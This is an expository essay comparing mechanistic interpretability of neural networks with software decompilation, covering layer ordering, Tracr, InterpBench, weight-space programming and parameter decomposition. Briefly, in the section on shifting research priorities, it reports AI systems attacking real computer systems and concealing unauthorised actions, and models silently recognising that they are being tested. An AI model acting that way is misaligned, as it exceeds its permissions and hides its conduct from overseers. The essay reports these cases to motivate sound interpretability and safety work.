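Olah argues that nobody can understand a language model by listing what it does with each input, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{47}$ different texts. An operating system also has too many possible inputs to list, but engineers can often work out how one behaves because its code is a compact description that covers all of them. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does with every input.

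A line such as `y = x + 5` means little until the reader knows what `x` and `y` stand for. Olah therefore says that finding features, the network's variables, is arguably the central task of interpretability. Modularity matters less on this view. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but Olah finds it terrifying to imagine a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables. If he is right, superposition is a worse problem for interpretability than anything resembling inlining.

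Reverse engineers seldom try to understand a whole program. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recorded advice from the reverse engineer Itay Yona, who considers full decompilation a massive waste of time. Experts instead run the program on many inputs, guess what it does inside, look for inputs that would distinguish between their guesses, and read closely only the code that matters for their question. For example, an analyst can find where Photoshop checks its serial number by entering a wrong one, which opens a pop-up window. With a breakpoint on every call that opens such a window, the analyst can see which call was responsible and trace its callers back to the check.

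Yona also looks for motifs, patterns that rarely occur outside one kind of task. Floating-point multiplication, for example, is unusual in most code but common in decompression. A call from the code that handles input images is weak evidence of what a block does, but if the block is also full of floating-point multiplications, it is very likely decompressing the images. This inference works because image formats are standard and well documented. Nanda's notes call this a "big disanalogy" with neural networks, because it takes a lot of work to find out how a network represents its inputs.

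"Decompiling a neural network" can also mean recovering a trained network from an executable, the form into which developers often compile networks to run on phones and other small devices. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this by identifying each operation, such as a convolution, then recovering its settings, its weights and its connections to other operations. The researchers tested it on 96 executables made from 12 models. After they corrected a few errors, the networks recovered from the 88 executables with full-precision weights gave practically the same predictions as the originals. For the eight with reduced precision, the top prediction matched 72% of the time on average. NeuroDeX has a source to recover, which is the network before compilation. It outputs weights in the programming framework PyTorch, which is where interpretability researchers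 begin, and doesn't explain what those weights have learned to do.

### When two layers can change places

Whether scheduling has a counterpart in networks depends on when two layers can run in either order. Take two successive layers, $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the original order, the residual stream ends up as

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big),$$

and in the opposite order as

$$x + f_2(x) + f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big).$$

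These are equal exactly when

$$f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) - f_2(x) \;=\; f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big) - f_1(x).$$

The left side is how much layer 1's output changes what layer 2 adds. The right side is the same quantity with the roles swapped. The simplest way to satisfy the equation is for both sides to be zero:

$$f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) = f_2(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_1\big(x + f_2(x)\big) = f_1(x).$$

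The condition on $f_2$ excludes a read-after-write dependency, in which layer 2 reads something that layer 1 wrote. The condition on $f_1$ excludes a write-after-read dependency, in which layer 2 changes something that layer 1 has to read first. Write-after-write dependencies don't arise, because both layers add to the stream and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

The two sides can also be equal but nonzero. For example, two identical layers can swap places no matter how much the second depends on the first. Similarly, a program can add 3 and 5 to a register in either order, although the usual dependency rules, which are safe but stricter than necessary, forbid the exchange.

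For a numerical example, let the stream have four coordinates, $(a, b, c, d)$, and let

$$f_1 = \big(0,\ 0,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(2a),\ 0\big), \qquad f_2 = \big(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(b + wc)\big).$$

Layer 1 reads $a$ and writes to $c$. Layer 2 reads $b$ and writes to $d$, and the weight $w$ determines how much it also reads from $c$. Starting from $(1, 3, 0, 0)$, the results are:

| Weight | Layer 1 first | Layer 2 first |
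|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | (1, 3, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 2, 3) |
| $w = -1$ | (1, 3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2, 3) |

With $w = 0$, neither layer reads what the other writes, so the order makes no difference. With $w = -1$, layer 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2) = 1$ if it runs second and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 0) = 3$ if it runs first. But for inputs where $a$ is $-1$, layer 1 adds nothing, so the layers can swap places even with $w = -1$. Similarly, the store through `p` in the scheduling example conflicted with an earlier load only if `p` contained the load's address.

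Here $w$ is the inner product of the direction that layer 1 writes, $(0,0,1,0)$, and the direction that layer 2 reads, $(0,1,w,0)$. In a real network these directions are spread over thousands of coordinates, but researchers can still multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to get what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

Virtual weights in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, because superposition gives even unrelated features some overlap. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so anything one layer writes slightly changes what the next layer reads. If layer 2 in the example first scaled its input to a fixed length, layer 1's write of 2 to $c$ would reduce layer 2's reading of $b$ by about 15%, even with $w = 0$, because it lengthens the vector from $\sqrt{10}$ to $\sqrt{14}$. For real layers, it is therefore more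 useful to measure how much an exchange changes the output, as researchers have done by swapping the layers of trained transformers.

### Paths as a data-flow graph

Single assignment form removed accidental constraints by giving every write its own name, and the same step works for a network. If $u_l$ stands for what layer $l$ adds, then layer $l$ reads $x_0 + u_0 + \dots + u_{l-1}$, and the data-flow graph has an edge from each contribution to every later layer. A 24-layer model has 48 components if attention and MLPs count separately. Adding the input and output makes 50 nodes and 1,225 edges. Every such model has all of these edges, so the graph is informative only once researchers know which ones matter.

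For layers that only multiply by a matrix, simple algebra gives the answer. If layer 1 adds $Ax$ and layer 2 multiplies what it reads by $B$, the result is

$$(I + B)(I + A)\,x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx.$$

Each term is a path from input to output: straight through, through layer 1 only, through layer 2 only, and through both. Swapping the layers turns $BA$ into $AB$ and leaves the other three terms unchanged, so only the path through both layers depends on their order. Every term is also written directly as a function of the input, much as a decompiler's expression propagation replaced `r4_1` with `f - a`. Olah makes a similar comparison for attention-only transformers, the small models without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues studied. Researchers can describe all of such a model's operations using its inputs and outputs, just as they can describe some functions without mentioning intermediate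 variables.

The number of paths doubles with each component, so 48 linear components would have about 281 trillion. Expanding a network into paths therefore helps only if nearly all of them are negligible or researchers can group them.

Nonlinear layers cause a more basic problem. In the example with $w = -1$, layer 2 receives 3 from the initial vector and $-2$ from layer 1, and it outputs 1. Passing the two inputs through the ReLU separately gives 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1. One remedy is to record whether each neuron is on or off for a given input and keep that state fixed. An active ReLU then multiplies by 1, so the contributions are 3 and $-2$, which add up to 1.

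But this remedy can hide a layer's effect. If $a$ is 2, layer 1 adds 4, the sum inside the ReLU is $-1$, and the neuron is off, so both paths through it contribute zero. Without layer 1 the output would have been 3, so the sum over paths leaves out a large effect of layer 1.

Attention has a similar difficulty. A head calculates from the residual stream how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions. If these attention weights are held fixed, the copying is linear and the contributions of different paths can be added together. But fixing them leaves out how the head calculated them, which is the essential step in an induction head. Elhage and colleagues recovered that step by expanding the attention scores separately.

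A graph with fixed neuron states and attention weights describes the network's computation on a single input. This makes it closer to an execution trace than to a decompiler's data-flow graph, which holds for every run. Combining graphs from many prompts has the same limitation as combining traces, since the result can miss behavior that none of the sampled inputs triggered.

### Steps that a network needs twice

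A program can find someone's maternal grandmother by calling one function twice, as in `mother(mother(x))`. If a standard transformer performs this lookup in layers 8 to 12, the first result might not be ready until layer 12, and it can't go back through those layers. The network then needs another copy of the lookup in later layers, unless it has memorised grandmothers as separate facts. It can also avoid the copy by writing the mother's name as part of its answer, because the new token starts again at the first layer.

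This resembles a binary in which the compiler has inlined both calls. If $g$ is the lookup, the two copies might have the form

$$f_8(x) = W_8\, g(R_8\, x), \qquad f_{20}(x) = W_{20}\, g(R_{20}\, x),$$

where each $R$ extracts the person from the stream and each $W$ writes the answer back. (The subscripts mark where each copy starts, and each may occupy several layers.) Because $R$ and $W$ can differ between the copies, comparing their weights directly could miss the match. Tools for finding inlined functions ignore register names for much the same reason.

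But a compiler makes both copies from one original, so they start out identical, whereas training adjusts each copy separately. The upper copy may learn facts only about people who tend to come up as an intermediate answer. The two copies might share most of their facts or only a few, and there is no original to settle whether to call them one function. The argument also applies only to a step that must come both before and after another. If a network needs a lookup just once on any given input, it can store the lookup in one place, late enough for all its uses.

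### When activations decide what runs next

An ordinary transformer's layers always run in the same order, unlike the blocks of a flattened function. Li and colleagues rely on a similar regularity in the networks they decompile, where any valid input executes every operation. But a layer can run without contributing anything. In the four-coordinate example with $w = -1$, the link from layer 1 to layer 2 carries a signal when $a$ is positive and none when $a$ is negative, although the wiring is the same.

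Mixture-of-experts models come closest to having a dispatcher. Each of their layers can contain many MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects a few for each token, for instance those with the highest scores $r_e \cdot x$, where $e$ indexes the experts. Someone reading only the weights sees every expert as a possible next step, because the activations determine which ones run. Attention similarly selects the positions a token receives information from. Each ReLU neuron is also active or inactive depending on its input, so a layer with $m$ neurons can have up to $2^m$ patterns of active and inactive neurons.

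Researchers can test whether this makes the weights insufficient by checking if the same links matter across many inputs. If the links change, researchers need recorded activations to find out which step follows which. A deobfuscator can delete a flattened program's state variable once the transitions are known, because the variable has no other purpose. Researchers can't delete the vector that a router reads, because it also carries the content the experts work on.

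### No source, and no documented compiler

A more serious objection than differences in layout is that a network may have no source code to recover. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but not the capabilities it produces. Yona's advice to think like the programmer assumes that a programmer chose among a few sensible ways to write the code, but training need not favour steps that a person would find sensible. A network's behaviour could come from thousands of small statistical adjustments, with no description much shorter than the weights.

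One answer is that decompilers don't recover the source either, and analysts still find their output useful. This defends the search for explanations but weakens the analogy with decompilation. DREAM and SAILR can both produce correct code for the same function, and Basque and colleagues could show that SAILR's version was closer to what the programmer wrote. Nobody can check explanations of a network this way. Olah defines a feature as whatever a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons, which suggests a possible substitute for the source. That would give researchers something definite to recover, though they can't inspect the larger network because it is imagined.

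Even if a network had a source program, no one could recover it by running training backwards. SAILR works because its developers knew which GCC passes produce gotos. Each of those passes takes a complete program and preserves its behaviour, so it makes sense to undo them in reverse order. But a training step is meant to change the network's behaviour, and it doesn't start from a finished program.

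Training may still leave recognisable patterns. In the notes on Yona, Nanda proposes training a small model on a behaviour, working out how the model implements it, extracting a fingerprint, and scanning a large network for that fingerprint. Nanda says a match would be suggestive, not proof. BINO uses roughly this approach on inlined methods, and its failures show the risk that a fingerprint from a small model won't fit a large model that has adapted the mechanism to its surroundings.

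Researchers also have an advantage over most analysts of binaries because they can save a network's weights throughout training and watch a mechanism form. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, without realizing that one developed from the other.

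### Overlapping features and rival decompositions

Superposition threatens the part of the comparison that Olah relies on most. Most bytes in a program's memory represent one thing, so a reverse engineer can divide memory into variables and study them separately. If a network stores many features in overlapping directions, researchers don't have this division to start from and would have to estimate the variables with a tool such as an SAE. Any error in the estimate would carry over into every operation they describe using those variables.

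Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes how much superposition there is. The best-known case is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron uses the combination of neurons that was supposed to represent the car. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were.

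Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises another Goodfire result, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

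If these results hold up, the activations divide into variables better than most researchers believed. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, describes the Qwen audits as preliminary, and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The percentages also concern single neurons, and a network could have a clear label on every neuron and still spread one step of its computation over neurons in six layers.

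That leaves the possibility that many decompositions fit a network equally well. Suppose one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, produces some intermediate values and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, uses them. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_{\text{out}}\, W_{\text{in}} = \big(W_{\text{out}} M^{-1}\big)\big(M\, W_{\text{in}}\big).$$

The right side has different intermediate values but the same output on every input, so behaviour alone can't show which values are the real variables. A ReLU between the matrices spoils path expansion, but it helps to identify the variables by ruling out most of these alternatives. In general, the only remaining changes that leave the output unchanged are renumbering the neurons and rescaling them by positive amounts. Olah adds that activation functions encourage features to line up with neurons, just as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store data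 in bytes.

The residual stream has no activation function acting on its coordinates. Ignoring the rescaling steps, one could rotate everything the layers write to it and apply the opposite rotation to everything they read from it without changing what the network computes. Computations that span layers must pass their intermediate results through this stream, where the choice of variables is least constrained.

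Deciding where a circuit begins and ends is harder still. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how training selects among circuits and concluded that the real problem was drawing their boundaries, which had looked like a detail. Interventions can help when two explanations predict different effects from changing one activation, because researchers can make the change and see which prediction is right. When the explanations agree on every intervention, as two correct decompilations of a function agree on every input, researchers can only prefer the simpler one. There is reason to be cautious about that preference, since the decompiler DREAM produces output that is free of gotos but far from the source.

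### The move away from complete explanations

Complete explanations have proved difficult even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that Hilton's team at the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The team put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 but did not succeed. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because a reverse engineer can usually understand a binary of a few hundred bytes without much trouble.

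Interpretability teams at two large AI companies have meanwhile changed their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's main aim had been to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

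Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but most of the reasons given for shifting to explanations of particular incidents concern what safety work needs. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. The shift is therefore only modest evidence against comparing networks to compiled programs. Yona would probably recognise the new approach, which starts from an incident and looks for the part of the network that explains it.

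Some newer tools describe a network's internal state without trying to recover the mechanism behind it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally represented that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Such a description is like a note on what a program's memory contains at a breakpoint. It can be very useful to an investigator, but it doesn't show which layers produced the activation or how later layers use it.

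## Experiments on networks whose program is known

Developers of decompilers have both a program and its machine-level version. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, also called Tracr, that gives interpretability researchers the same pair for transformers. It takes a short program and, without any training, sets the weights of a standard transformer so that the network carries out the program. Researchers who study the weights can then check their explanation against the program.

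### From RASP to weights

Tracr's source language, RASP, describes computations using operations a transformer can perform. Most RASP variables have one value for each position in the text. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions by using `select` to choose which positions each position reads from and `aggregate` to average the values there. Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head.

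The paper's main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
frac_x = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), is_x)
```

For the text `xacx`, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_x` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program's data-flow graph, with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce.
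3. It translates each node on its own, elementwise operations into MLPs and pairs of `select` and `aggregate` into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any depth.
6. It writes out the weight matrices, merging blocks that share a layer.

The fifth step has the same effect as static single assignment, because no operation can overwrite another's result.

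The compiled example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. It has four layers because Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and MLPs and start with attention. The first MLP computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_x`, and the other two layers do nothing.

### Operations that fit in more than one layer

Assigning blocks to layers is Tracr's version of instruction scheduling. Finding the smallest network is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb. It measures the longest path from the input to each node, uses this to limit where the node can go, and merges layers whose blocks can run in parallel. Lindner and colleagues call the result "correct but sometimes suboptimal". According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Tracr's networks often have more layers than they need.

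Many programs also leave a choice. Here is a longer one, in simplified notation, where `k` is the position that a head reads from and `q` is the position that receives the result:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")                                # MLP
frac_x = aggregate(select(k <= q), is_x)                # attention
prev   = aggregate(select(k == q - 1), tokens)          # attention
first  = aggregate(select(k == 0), tokens)              # attention
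out    = frac_x if prev == first else 0                 # MLP
```

The program returns `frac_x` wherever the previous token is the same as the first token of the text, and 0 elsewhere. For `xacx`, the output is 0, 1/2, 0, 0. An MLP with one neuron per letter can compute the last line. Let $\mathrm{prev}_v$ be 1 if the previous token is the letter $v$ and 0 otherwise, and define $\mathrm{first}_v$ in the same way. Then

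$$\mathrm{out} = \sum_v \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{prev}_v + \mathrm{first}_v + \mathrm{frac\_x} - 2\big).$$

If both tokens are $v$, that neuron outputs `frac_x`. For any other letter, the sum inside the ReLU is at most $1 + 0 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

Four layers are enough for the whole program:

| Layer | Has to contain | Can also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | `prev`, `first` |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | nothing |
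| Attention 2 | `frac_x` | `prev`, `first` |
| MLP 2 | `out` | nothing |

The operations `prev` and `first` read only the input, and only `out` uses their results, so each can go in either attention layer. This gives four networks with the same heads and the same output on every text. A researcher who looks for `prev` after the first MLP would find it there in two of them. The program determines which operations feed which others, but the layer numbers depend partly on the compiler's choices. A test that marks an explanation wrong for naming another layer therefore requires a specific layer where the program allows either.

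Tracr's networks contain chains of steps. In a sorting program, for example, one attention layer and the MLP after it count how many tokens are smaller than each token, and a second attention layer moves each token to its place. But Tracr never splits an elementwise operation between two MLPs, so its networks can't be used to test whether a tool would recognise a feature that two layers build together. The networks also have no superposition.

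Lindner and colleagues added superposition by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. The network for `frac_x` worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original had a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. Training only the compression matrix had changed how the network represented one of the program's variables, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

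### Translating weights back into code

Because Tracr compiles programs automatically, it can also produce training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them. They trained a transformer to read a network's weight matrices, one matrix per input token, and write the program. They based the decompiler's design on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

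On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 73% behaved like the original and 26% matched its source exactly. Some differences were harmless, as when the decompiler wrote `abs(x)` where the source had `x if x > 0 else 0`, which gives the same result because `x` was a count and couldn't be negative. Matching behaviour was also easier than it may seem, because many of the generated programs behaved alike. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

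The decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile. It was also trained only on Tracr's weights, which are mostly zero and follow regular patterns, while ordinary training produces dense weights. One way to avoid this problem is to constrain training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who trained a restricted kind of transformer that people can then convert into a readable program.

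In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study small GPT-2-style models that learned formal tasks, such as copying text or checking brackets, through ordinary training. Nobody wrote a program for these models, but theorists had already proposed short algorithms for several of the tasks, so the researchers can compare their results with these.

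Their method first translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP, using one variable for each path through the residual stream. The input supplies two variables, the tokens and their positions. In each layer, every head makes a new version of each existing variable, and the MLP adds one more. With $H$ heads, $n$ variables become

$$n + Hn + 1.$$

A network with four heads per layer therefore has 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. In the second layer, each head's attention scores involve $11 \times 11 = 121$ pairs of variables. To limit this growth, the method expands the network in stages and prunes as it goes. It uses trainable gates to remove the parts that hardly affect the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple named operations such as "key equals query".

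Huang and colleagues count a program as causally faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. A single wrong token makes the whole input a mismatch. The method often found short programs for networks that still worked on texts longer than those in training. One program copied text with an induction head, and another tracked brackets by counting them. The method didn't succeed on networks that failed on longer texts.

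Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks rely on more entangled mechanisms. The method could also be part of the reason. It replaces the network's rescaling steps with fixed linear ones, an approximation that the paper reports tends to hold for the networks that generalise to longer texts. It also translates each MLP into its own operation, so a function that two MLPs compute together would at first appear as two operations.

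### Trained networks with planted circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to get networks whose circuits are known but whose weights look like those of trained networks. They based 85 of them on Tracr programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* lists InterpBench alongside a set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, and 59 of InterpBench's programs come from that set.

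The training method relies on interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces part of its internal activity with what that part would produce on another input. Suppose a head in the new network is meant to compute `prev`. At the second position of `xacx`, the program outputs 1/2, because the previous token and the first token are both `x`. If we replace `prev` with its value from `caca`, the previous token becomes `c` and the output changes to 0. Training rewards the new network if its output changes in the same way when the head's activations are replaced with those from `caca`.

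An earlier form of this training intervened only on the parts that had an assigned job, so the remaining parts could contribute to the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues also intervene on those parts and penalise any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave the right result every time on the validation data. The weights of these networks are distributed much more like an ordinary network's than Tracr's weights are.

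Researchers can use this to rank tools that search for circuits. Earlier comparisons didn't settle whether ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, was better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better than the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components.

InterpBench is limited as a test for computations that span layers, because Gupta and colleagues match each layer of a Tracr network to the same layer of the network being trained. Their training therefore rewards the network for keeping every step in its planned layer, which ordinary training does not do. A tool could find every circuit in these Tracr-based networks and still miss a computation that two layers share.

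### A Breakout player written by a language model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network that plays Breakout. In this game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network has 20,486 weights and two hidden layers of 32 units, and Astra wrote it in a single reply without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and then tried to turn the network back into a program.

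Two agents attempted the task, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5. Each received the network's weights and architecture, and the game's rules and source code. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both wrote Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Across 1,000 games, the programs and the network each averaged 502.9 points.

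The two agents also agreed on how the network works. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. The network ignores the bricks.

Several things made this network easy to read. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer. Its weights are also very large, up to 1,000, which makes many units act like switches. To see why that helps, take a unit with an S-shaped activation that compares two columns on the board. Let $d$ be the whole number of columns between them and let the unit compute

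$$\sigma\big(w\,(d - 0.5)\big).$$

| Difference $d$ | Output for $w = 200$ | Output for $w = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.664 |

With the large weight, the unit is saturated for every possible $d$, so `d >= 1` describes it completely. The output changes gradually with the small weight, and later units can use every small difference, so no single condition can replace the unit. Rounding its output to 0 or 1 then changes what the network computes.

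For comparison, Goworek and colleagues use a network that learned by trial and error with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its weights have a median size of 0.08, nearly all of them are nonzero, and the largest is below 9. A third network, a Breakout player written by Opus 5.5, supports the explanation. The units that decide its move have weights of only ±3. The agents could translate it exactly for boards that can occur in a game, but not for impossible boards, where those units may be only partly on. The units in Astra's network always switch fully on or off, so the programs decompiled from it were correct on impossible boards too.

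The agents also decompiled weaker networks, including two that scored 14 and 1, and reproduced those networks' mistakes in every state tested. When the researchers told the agents nothing about the game, the agents' programs still reproduced the output of Astra's network. So the agents weren't simply writing good Breakout programs from their knowledge of the game.

But these networks began as programs, so the results are weak evidence about networks that learned from data. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and showed Astra the weights. Astra usually worked out where things are on the board but not how the game works. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but didn't realise that the player hits a mole by standing still. Astra had no tools in this test, so the result isn't directly comparable with the decompilation. Astra is also worse at writing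 weights when it has no clear set of rules to follow. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size.

The study was a three-day sprint, and language models from the families under test wrote most of its code. Only an instruction barred the two decompilers from running the network, although another agent later checked that neither had run it.

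### Splitting the weights instead of the layers

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start instead from the weights of the whole network. They put all the weights into one vector, $\theta$, and look for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that each have as many entries as $\theta$, so a component can include weights from any number of layers. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. All the weights involved would form one component, and removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't need the fact.

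Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three conditions:

- *They add up to the original weights.* Training minimises the squared difference between $\theta$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- *Each input needs only a few of them.* The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the most important ones and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest.
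- *Each component is simple.* Training pushes down the total rank of a component's matrices. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

The first condition rules out cheating by adding components, because the components must still sum to the network's weights. A sparse dictionary has no such constraint, so it can always add finer-grained features.

To test the method on a computation that spans layers, the researchers trained a small network with 100 inputs to compute

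$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each of them. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the MLPs have to supply 100 ReLU functions. They have only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers. If each neuron computed one function, half the functions would be missing. Training instead spread each function over many neurons in both layers, whose contributions add up in the residual stream.

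The researchers knew which 100 functions the network had to compute. They could calculate each neuron's contribution to each function from the original weights, by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads $x_i$ by how strongly it affects $y_i$. The method found components that closely matched these contributions in both layers. The method made more errors than on a version of the network with all 50 neurons in one layer, including more components that handled two functions at once.

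Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$W^l \approx \sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top,$$

and train small networks to predict how important each piece is on a given input, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. They then multiply the piece by

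$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ stays as it is, while one with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random changes and penalises high values of $g$.

Removing random combinations of the pieces thought unimportant catches errors that removing them all together would miss. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, which shows that the network uses both.

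The stochastic method also succeeded on the two-layer test, and on a harder one with 102 functions and 17 neurons in each of three layers. But each piece belongs to a single matrix, so the method doesn't produce components that span layers by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues had to group the pieces, which was easy because they knew the functions and could see which pieces became important for the same input. They write that networks without a known answer will need a general grouping method. The results also varied with the random starting values.

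Both methods still favour computations that stay in one layer. If one rank-one piece can compute a function in a single layer, splitting the function across two layers takes at least two pieces. The attribution-based method then counts a total rank of two instead of one, and the stochastic method penalises two importance values. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have more trouble finding components that span more layers.

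The largest network that researchers have decomposed as a whole in this way appears to be a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 were important at any one position in a text. The main change from the stochastic method is that training also searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

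How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones remain. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss, a measure of its prediction error:

| Version | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removals | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

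The decomposition is much less reliable under deliberate attack. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original network's (zero when they agree) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. The search can weaken pieces only to the extent that they are rated unimportant by the method, so some of those pieces must matter in combination. The paper argues that complete robustness may not be desirable, but it doesn't treat the present level as sufficient. The researchers also mostly analyzed individual pieces and rarely grouped them into larger components.

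Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reach a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, but their main evaluation covers only one of its weight matrices. They train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output directly, together with a sparse set of features in the residual stream. To connect pieces from different layers, they calculate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_2\, e_1\big]\,\langle u_1, v_2 \rangle .$$

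Here $e_1$ is how strongly the first piece writes along its direction $u_1$, $g_2$ is whether the second piece is active, and $v_2$ is the direction that the second piece reads. The score is high when the two pieces are active on the same text and the second reads what the first writes. Cao and colleagues used the score to trace connections within a previously discovered circuit in GPT-2 small that works out who receives something in a sentence. The score suits a chain of steps, but two pieces that build the same feature in parallel needn't read each other's output, so they could score close to zero even though they belong to one computation.

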